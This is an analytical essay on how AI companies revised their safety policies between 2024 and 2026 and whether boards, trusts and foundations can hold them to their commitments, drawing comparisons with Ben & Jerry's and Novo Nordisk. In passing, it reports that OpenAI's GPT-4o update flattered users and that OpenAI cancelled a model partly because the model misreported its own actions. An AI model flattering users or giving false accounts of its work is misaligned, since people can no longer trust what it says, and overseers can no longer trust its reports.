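No single answer is conclusive. Staff often discover a rule's faults when they first have to follow it, so a suspiciously timed revision may have an innocent explanation. For example, Anthropic's original policy required a thorough assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 the company loosened this to six months. It gives a specific and plausible reason in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), saying that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well.

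A company can also announce a retreat in full, with its board's approval, and it is still a retreat.

### OpenAI's mission statement

American nonprofits describe their mission each year on a tax form. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), which covers 2023, gives the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, gives it as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Sam Altman signed the later form on 17 November 2025, the month after OpenAI completed its restructuring.

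A scholar of nonprofit accountability noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from a filing. Every earlier filing had included it, according to Fortune (2026). Writing for The Fletcher School, the scholar linked the omission to OpenAI's growing focus on profit, and thought it newsworthy partly because people were suing the company over wrongful deaths and psychological manipulation.

The word "safely" missing from OpenAI's tax form is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company seems to have brought the form into line with wording it already preferred. Its 2018 charter used almost the same short sentence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published six months before the restructuring, also opened with that sentence and followed it directly with a commitment to develop AI safely.

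The deletion of the words about financial return is more informative. OpenAI could hardly go on describing itself as free of any need for a return when it needed investors to fund years of losses and SoftBank had made part of its money depend on the restructuring. The company's finances changed first and its statement of purpose followed, which is close to what Burgelman described. But changing the mission did not free OpenAI from any specific duty, because neither version required a test, a budget or a delay.

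### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, contains specific duties. OpenAI revised it on 15 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and the company had just agreed to an investment from SoftBank. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

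OpenAI set four conditions for using this clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

The clause relies on an argument about marginal risk, which is the risk that one company adds to what others have already created. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI prevents little harm by guarding its own. But every lab can reason this way. Suppose a careless newcomer's model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious attack, and each lab that relaxes its safeguards in response adds another tenth of a point. Each of these labs can truthfully call its own contribution small, but if five of them relax, together they add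 half a point.

Critics also objected to other changes. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had made it optional to test whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. It also noted that a persuasive chatbot isn't necessarily dangerous, since researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that talking to one could lead people to question conspiracy theories. Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* cites a former employee's complaint that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models trained further for a particular purpose) and had left this off its list of changes.

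The same revision made one rule stricter. OpenAI had been publishing reports on whether a model's capabilities had crossed a dangerous threshold, and it now promised reports on its safeguards too. According to The Decoder, it planned to publish both with each new model. But that same week, it launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

The Decoder also points out that the new framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing. That only loosely fits the pattern of practice changing before policy, because the clause about rivals concerns safeguards, not the length of tests. OpenAI wrote the clause before it needed it, and must tell the public if it uses it. An outsider could therefore check whether OpenAI had made the announcement, but would have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the risk.

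### Google's AI Principles

Google gave up a clearer promise, a list it published in 2018 of AI applications it would not pursue. The list came after employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. According to Data Center Dynamics, the list included weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technologies likely to cause overall harm.

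Google removed the whole passage from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) used screenshots to show the earlier text in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Google replaced the passage with a promise of "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback mechanisms, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

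Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for AI leadership (Fortune, 2025) and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Google published the post shortly before its annual results and about two weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration.

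Google replaced its 2018 promise not to build AI weapons with a promise of "appropriate" oversight, which is harder to check. A journalist could have shown that Google broke the old promise by finding a contract for an AI weapon. To show that the oversight was not "appropriate", the journalist would need internal records and an agreed meaning for the word. A person can recognize this difference and still accept Google's reasons for the change, or think the 2018 promise was a mistake because a democracy needs weapons and someone has to make them.

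Google also announced the new principles without plainly saying what it had deleted. According to another report in Fortune (2025), when reporters asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred them to the blog post, which did not mention the promises. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the closest the post came to mentioning them was a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly. The letter also cites a 2021 Wired article on Google's renewed efforts to work with the Pentagon. If Wired was right, Google had been moving back towards military customers for several years before it changed the text, although much military work does not involve weapons and would not have broken the promise.

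No surprise product inside Google explains this revision. Competition with other AI companies and demand from governments are likelier causes.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy contained the best-known stopping condition in the industry. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, said the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

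On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment in version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research.

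If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could pose catastrophic risk, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections and its own are worse. In the most likely situation, where several labs are close together and at least one is careless, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

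Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was that governments had acted slowly. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. A RAND report had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

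Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose. That is a fair point in its favour, because outsiders would have found such a change much harder to notice. One executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so it had not promised to keep them permanently. But many people had understood the policy as binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

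The revision took effect on the day Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei to demand looser terms for the Pentagon. The timing was probably a coincidence, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon two days later and a policy of that length takes more than a weekend to write. Anthropic's commercial position matters more, because Claude Code was growing very fast and a pause would have cost the company far more than in 2023.

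It is harder to say whether the old rule was about to bind. Anthropic wrote in February that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI greatly accelerating AI research, a judgement based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The old policy had a similar threshold with stricter safeguards. The definitions differ, so we can't be sure, but within nine months of the rewrite the old policy might well have required Anthropic to meet those safeguards or stop.

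Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with duties that outsiders can partly check, though none would require it to stop training a model. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and submit some of these reports to outside reviewers. It also publishes a list of safety goals with dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met one of these goals on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to build a method of finding weaknesses in its safeguards that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the target in advance.

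### Smaller changes near a threshold

Two less famous revisions came even closer to when a rule would apply. In May 2025 Anthropic was about to adopt its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. These include protection against model theft. On 14 May the company narrowed that requirement so that it no longer had to defend against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who turned against it. Later that month it put ASL-3 into effect for Opus 4, one of the models that led to Claude Code's rapid growth.

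Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The argument is reasonable, but the timing was poor because the company relaxed a standard days before it had to meet it. Still, Anthropic adopted the rest of ASL-3, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Because of the policy, the company did substantial work before a very profitable launch.

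The other revision, on 8 July 2026, concerned the threshold for AI accelerating AI research. Anthropic counts this as met if progress doubles and AI is plausibly a major cause. If a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, progress is ninefold, and a doubled rate would mean two such years in one:

9 × 9 = 81-fold progress in a year

In July Anthropic clarified that, to meet the threshold, this rate must also be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to the old speed. The tools have doubled progress compared with what would have happened without them, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasoned that steady progress is not the runaway acceleration it wants to catch. A critic could answer that the tools would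 already be powerful enough to cause that acceleration once whatever was slowing progress went away.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later examined the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the change. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that these models posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. So the rule may have been close to binding when Anthropic reworded it. Anthropic disclosed the change in its changelog and near the start of its *Risk Report* (2026), and declared the threshold met four months later anyway.

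### Revisions that made rules stricter

Anthropic has also tightened its policy. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, but in the same update it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings for the trust.

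The July 2026 version also strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Anthropic now has to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report. But it no longer has to show the complete report to all its ordinary staff, only to at least 200 employees. Anthropic made this change because it wanted to restrict very sensitive information as the company grew.

Most of the stricter rules in this group concern reporting and oversight, while the looser ones more often concern what a company must not do. Reporting takes some staff time, but a prohibition can prevent a company from releasing a product. OpenAI is an exception. After its GPT-4o update flattered users in 2025, it promised to consider blocking releases over problems such as deception, and in September 2026 it cancelled a model partly because the model misreported its own actions. With so few revisions, the pattern could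 easily be a coincidence.

| Revision | Old rule about to bind? | Effect on obligations | Approval | Plainly announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, weapons and surveillance, February 2025 | Possibly | Replaced a prohibition with a process | Not stated | New text yes, deletion no |
| OpenAI, clause about rivals, April 2025 | No sign of it | Weaker, with a duty to disclose any use | Not stated | Yes, but a critic found an omission |
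| Anthropic, insider threats, May 2025 | Yes | Weaker | Board, after consulting the trust | Yes |
| OpenAI, mission statement, November 2025 | It set no specific rule | Changed wording only | Altman signed the form | No |
| Anthropic, pausing, February 2026 | Perhaps within months | Weaker, with new duties to report | Board, after consulting the trust | Yes |
| Anthropic, outside reviewers, April 2026 | No | Stricter | Board, after consulting the trust | Yes |
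| Anthropic, research threshold, July 2026 | Possibly | Narrower | Board, after consulting the trust | Yes |

Google's revision looks most like erosion, because the company dropped a promise that outsiders could check without pointing this out. Anthropic's February revision is harder to classify. The company explained it at length, and one of its three reasons draws on what it had learned about testing. But the other two concern governments and what one company can manage alone, and the revision's main effect was to remove a duty to stop.

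### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic voluntarily delayed a model nine months after dropping its promise to pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on 30 November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

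Anthropic had also held back some releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and had restricted its own employees' use of another model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as calling such delays "costly". The six-week delay may cost Anthropic fairly little. It had released new models only three weeks earlier, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. It was also under pressure from protesters, more than 100 of whom had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

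With the delay, Anthropic's practice was now stricter than its policy required, which suggests that a lab can drop a promise without meaning to do the opposite. But the company can end the delay whenever it likes, whereas under the old policy critics could have held it to a published condition. Amodei has said the company could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

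*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that the industry needs to slow down. Amodei hopes to formalise the steps Anthropic has taken, and the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026). If Anthropic turns its recent delays into a rule, its written policy will again follow its practice, this time by becoming stricter.

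## Whether boards, trusts and foundation owners have held firm

A commitment such as Anthropic's recent delay is harder to drop if someone outside management can enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to arrange this by giving control of the board to people who don't represent investors. Sharma (2026) advises investors to ask who can make an AI company miss its revenue target, and whether that decision would stand if the chief executive objected (*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*).

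### What counts as a costly test

A board, trust or foundation has shown that it can stop a lab's priorities from drifting only if it has prevailed when keeping a commitment meant giving up revenue, speed or a deal. Legal power alone isn't enough, because the people who hold it may be unwilling to use it, or may use it and lose. But a power that nobody has tried to use is unproven rather than failed.

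A costly decision tests a lab's board only when the board and the chief executive disagree about it. If the chief executive decides to delay a model and the board agrees, the company loses revenue, but nobody learns whether the board could have imposed the delay on a chief executive who objected. Very few cases involve such a disagreement, and the best known took place at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

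Few boards have had more legal freedom to ignore investors than OpenAI's had in November 2023. It was a nonprofit board that controlled all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company that sold ChatGPT, and investors elected none of its directors. OpenAI told investors to think of their money as a donation, and its partnership terms put the nonprofit's purposes ahead of profit.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chair. They were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said in their announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

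Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and it assured OpenAI's staff of jobs. More than 700 employees, according to a timeline by the legal scholar Gadinis (2026), signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. OpenAI had only about 770 staff, according to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). Sutskever also signed the letter. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would come back. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

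The board acted within its legal rights, but it could not run OpenAI without researchers or chips. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its server access.

Employees also had money at stake in a pending share sale. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of such deals and considering valuing their OpenAI shares at zero. The sale went through in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. But staff had other reasons to side with Altman. Many were loyal to him, and the board had made a serious accusation against him without telling them what it was, so even employees who cared a great deal about safety had little reason to support the directors.

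The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, which published a summary in March 2024. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

Toner later described a closer connection with safety. On a podcast in May 2024, she said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The complaint about the launch may be less serious than it sounds, since OpenAI's own staff expected ChatGPT to be a minor preview. But a complaint about candour can also concern safety, because directors need reliable information from managers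 to judge whether a product is safe.

The board therefore failed to replace the chief executive. Nobody knows whether it could have held back a model for two months, with published evidence of a danger. That would have been a much smaller demand, and more of the staff might have supported it. The defeat still made things harder for later boards, because everyone at OpenAI had seen how quickly employees and Microsoft could reverse a board's decision.

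*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines companies that let self-appointed people override investors for the sake of a mission. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman was still in charge, the directors who cared most about safety had gone, and so had leading safety researchers. Some of those researchers might have left anyway, because the Superalignment team had long been short of chips.

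### The amoral drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to drop social commitments over time. In their model, this can happen even if most shareholders care about the commitments. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to cut its spending on pollution control offers $110. Someone with 100 of the company's billion shares gains $1,000 by selling and can't affect the outcome by refusing. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds. Directors who expect such a bid may cut the spending themselves, to keep the share price up and hold on to their jobs.

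*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, argues that the founders of AI labs limited the power of ordinary shareholders but left the labs exposed to employees and technology companies, which it calls "superstakeholders". These groups were given large stakes in future profits, so they want profit as much as any shareholder does. They also supply something the lab can't work without, and an unhappy research team can leave or a cloud company can withhold chips.

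The argument fits the events of November 2023 well, although the chapter presents its account of what the people involved were thinking as speculation. It is less convincing as a prediction that labs will always drift towards profit. Staff can use the same leverage against commercial interests, as Google's employees did in 2018 when they protested against its work on military drones. Staff who own shares are less likely to do this, but they still might.

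Labs gave out shares because they had little else to offer. A start-up can't pay top researchers or cloud suppliers fully in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to it. The chapter considers two ways around this:

- A lab could make the number of shares its employees receive depend on its safety record. But safety is hard to measure, and such awards typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear.
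- A lab could raise money through special debt and pay people in cash. With one kind of bond, it would not have to repay lenders if it met its social goals. Another kind would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would reduce the value of everyone else's. Few lenders are likely to want either.

### OpenAI's recapitalisation

Altman's dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Investors exchanged their rights to capped profits for ordinary shares.

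The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation has a separate right to appoint and remove every director of the company, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

OpenAI needed the agreement of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both states supervise charities. California's Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court after winning concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

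The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security issues. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a product (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that OpenAI must give her advance notice of significant governance changes.

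These powers are better suited to safety decisions than the ones the board had in 2023. A committee can stop a single release without dismissing anybody, so it's less likely to provoke a revolt. Its members can also cite a written duty, and a state official may go to court if OpenAI ignores its agreements. Not For Private Gain's *November update* quotes Jennings as saying her office was not shy about doing so.

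The main weakness in OpenAI's structure is the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. Gioino reported in June 2026 that nearly every director of the foundation was also a director of the company. To stop a launch they had approved as company directors, they would have to overrule their own decision as foundation directors. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, did not serve on the company's board.

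Critics disagree about how the foundation is likely to err. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try in 2023, but without lasting success. Fried has almost the opposite worry, because he thinks the directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, and that future directors may be less friendly to Altman and seriously harm investors. Both critics could be right, since the structure leaves so much to whoever holds the board seats.

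The foundation's wealth is another reason to be cautious about its independence. If it still owned 26% of OpenAI at the $1.25 trillion valuation of autumn 2026, its stake would be worth $325 billion, though new share issues have probably reduced the percentage. At 26%, a safety decision that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would leave the foundation with about $32 billion less to give away. Its directors could sincerely believe that they were protecting medical research by approving a release.

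The attorneys general could also loosen the terms. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask for this.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and its head of safety systems publicly defended the decision. If managers wanted to cancel the model, the committee didn't have to overrule anyone, so the cancellation doesn't establish that the committee's veto works.

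### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it gave control of its board to a trust instead of a charity. In 2023 it called the Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. They would concentrate on extreme events, for instance by making sure company leaders had reason to check models for catastrophic risks before racing to release them. The trustees choose their own successors.

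Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic added a second controlling group, its seven co-founders. The company's prospectus describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Stake in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | No |
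| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders can decide who gets the other three. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The article puts 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, so together the founders own roughly a tenth. But they hold just over half the general votes, and will keep them even after giving away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged to do.

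If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their special share follows the votes of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Many companies once used this arrangement to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace all the directors in one year.

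As long as the founders' share exists, nobody can buy control of Anthropic on the stock market, which also blocks the process Hart and Zingales described.

The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is not fully secure, because one of the four is a "designated" seat. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let the employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. If the staff sided with the founders, the trust could be sure of only three directors. Founders and employees could therefore overrule the trust together, as Mowshowitz concluded. In the terms of *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Anthropic has given a formal vote to employees, one of the groups that defeated OpenAI's board, although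 those who joined for the sake of safety might use it to protect the trust.

The trust was also slow to use its right to appoint directors. The Harvard chapter predicted that it would control the board by 2025 at the latest. Kingston, a business ethicist, quotes Anthropic's announcement that trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others, and under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust's majority had lasted only a few weeks, though the trust could have restored it by choosing a replacement.

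The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. By October 2026 the trustees were the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one place vacant. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They would need expert advice to tell whether a model was dangerous. But someone who has run a central bank may be better than a researcher at refusing a chief executive.

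### What the trust can do, and who can change it

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, describes Anthropic's trust as able to block important decisions. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust works mainly through the directors it chooses. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major actions, which gives those directors a chance to object.

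The trustees do have one direct power over risk. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But Sharma notes that if Anthropic relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument behind OpenAI's clause about rivals, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This is the argument a lab is most likely to use under competitive pressure, so the trustees may face their first costly test when asked to approve such a report.

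For three years, outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders might abolish these arrangements. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. In the original design, the trustees could agree on changes with either the board or the stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power.

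Fried told Gioino in June that this "kill switch" made Anthropic's structure more workable than OpenAI's, because trustees who don't want to be removed will compromise. An investor would find that reassuring, but someone who wants the trust to stop dangerous releases even when they are profitable would see the kill switch as the trust's biggest flaw.

The founders' share may have changed who can override the trust. If the listing left the supermajority rule unchanged and votes are counted in the ordinary way, outside investors can't reach a supermajority without the founders. The founders could then protect the trust from outside investors, but the trust would have little protection if the founders and large investors voted together.

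Anthropic published the trust agreement with its prospectus in October. The company, the trustees and the founders' group can enforce the agreement. Investors can too, but they must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. KSL reported that Anthropic's expected valuation was $1.5 trillion. If those voting shares made up two-thirds of the company's value, 10% of them would cost $100 billion.

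Before Anthropic published these terms, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* pointed out that shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the business but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let the company make money unsafely. Members of the public, who would suffer from an accident, have no right to sue under the agreement.

Anthropic has made expensive decisions, including refusing the Pentagon's terms and its recent delay. The executives wanted to do both, so the trust did not have to impose either. Fried considers Anthropic's structure untested and thinks other companies might copy it if it works for 10 or 15 years. The founders' control makes an early test less likely, since the trust will seldom need to overrule executives who share its aims. The trust would matter much more if the founders changed their minds under financial pressure, or after most of them had left.

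### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed by contract to protect the company's mission through an independent board whose members would choose their own successors. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the social mission and brand integrity, and Unilever for finance and operations.

The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades. In July 2021 the independent board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever objected. Several American states sold pension investments in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total, and the company's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, according to Gioino. The dispute can't account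 for all of that fall, because Unilever also warned investors about rising costs in the week of the board's announcement, and its shares dropped again in January 2022 over an unpopular takeover bid.

In 2022 Unilever gave Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee permanent rights to the business. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued but failed to get a court to block the deal, and later settled. Unilever eventually moved its ice cream brands into a separate company. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors ended up with exactly what they had tried to prevent.

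The independent board made a costly decision against its owner's wishes and held out for about a year. It lost partly because the contract divided authority by subject. The directors saw the licence as a question of social mission, but Unilever could treat its sale as a business matter. Releasing an AI model is likewise both a safety decision and a commercial one. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", but someone still has to decide which issues those are. If managers call a shorter test a scheduling matter, the rule may never apply.

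Anthropic's trust has a stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's directors did, because it chooses directors of the company that makes the decisions. Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's outright and could reorganise the business to bypass them.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

A foundation can overcome a company's board when it has the votes and is willing to use them. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk sells the diabetes and obesity medicines Ozempic and Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a charity, owns about 28% of the company's shares but has about 77% of the votes. By 2025 the company was losing ground in the United States to its rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half.

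In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive would leave. The foundation then pressed for broad changes to the board, while the chair, Helge Lund, wanted a more gradual renewal. They could not agree, and in October Lund and the six other independent directors announced that they would step down. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates in November. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, also became the company's chair.

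The foundation won a serious fight with experienced directors, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit lost its fight with Altman. But the foundation was trying to make the company more competitive, so employees and other shareholders probably had a financial reason to support it. No researchers threatened to leave, and no supplier threatened to withhold materials. The case is good evidence that a foundation's legal control can be real, but poor evidence that a foundation could use that control to make a company earn less.

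The Novo Nordisk Foundation was within its purpose when it acted commercially. Its statutes require it to provide a stable basis for the Novo companies' business and research, and to support science and humanitarian work. An AI lab's foundation has a different duty, and would sometimes have to act even when staff and investors all stood to lose by it.

### Evidence on foundation-owned companies

Novo Nordisk is one of many Danish companies controlled by foundations, and Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied them for decades. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three colleagues compared Danish foundation-owned companies with other Danish firms. The foundations kept their shares longer and replaced managers less often. About 60% of the foundation-owned companies survived for 40 years, compared with about 10% of the others. Those figures correspond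 to losing about 1.3% of the companies each year in the first group and 5.6% in the second:

0.987⁴⁰ ≈ 0.6 and 0.944⁴⁰ ≈ 0.1

Foundation ownership probably did not cause the whole difference. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so many of the firms that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. A company's survival also doesn't show that it kept commitments that threatened its profits, because a company can survive by abandoning them.

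*Foundation ownership, reputation, and labour* (2017), which Thomsen wrote with Christa Børsting, comes closer to measuring conduct that costs money. It used Danish company and employment data and found that foundation-owned firms paid their employees better and kept them longer. But well-paid, loyal staff can also benefit a business, and Danish employees can bargain for themselves, while most of the people an AI accident might harm cannot.

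Foundation-owned companies also seem to do better when the foundation keeps some distance from management. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann studied 113 such companies in Denmark. Companies performed better financially when they scored higher on "managerial distance", their measure of how clearly the foundation's board was separate from the company it owned. They suggested that a separate board can more easily judge the business as an owner would. Well-run companies may be more willing to separate the boards in the first place, so the result doesn't prove that separation improves performance.

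Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial results, not safety, but their reasoning also applies to a foundation that has to review its company's safety decisions. Delaware's condition about separate directors gives OpenAI a little of that separation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* raises the opposite concern about Anthropic: its trustees, who serve one-year terms, may not stay long enough to feel like owners.

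## Whether independent safety authority and outside checks have held firm

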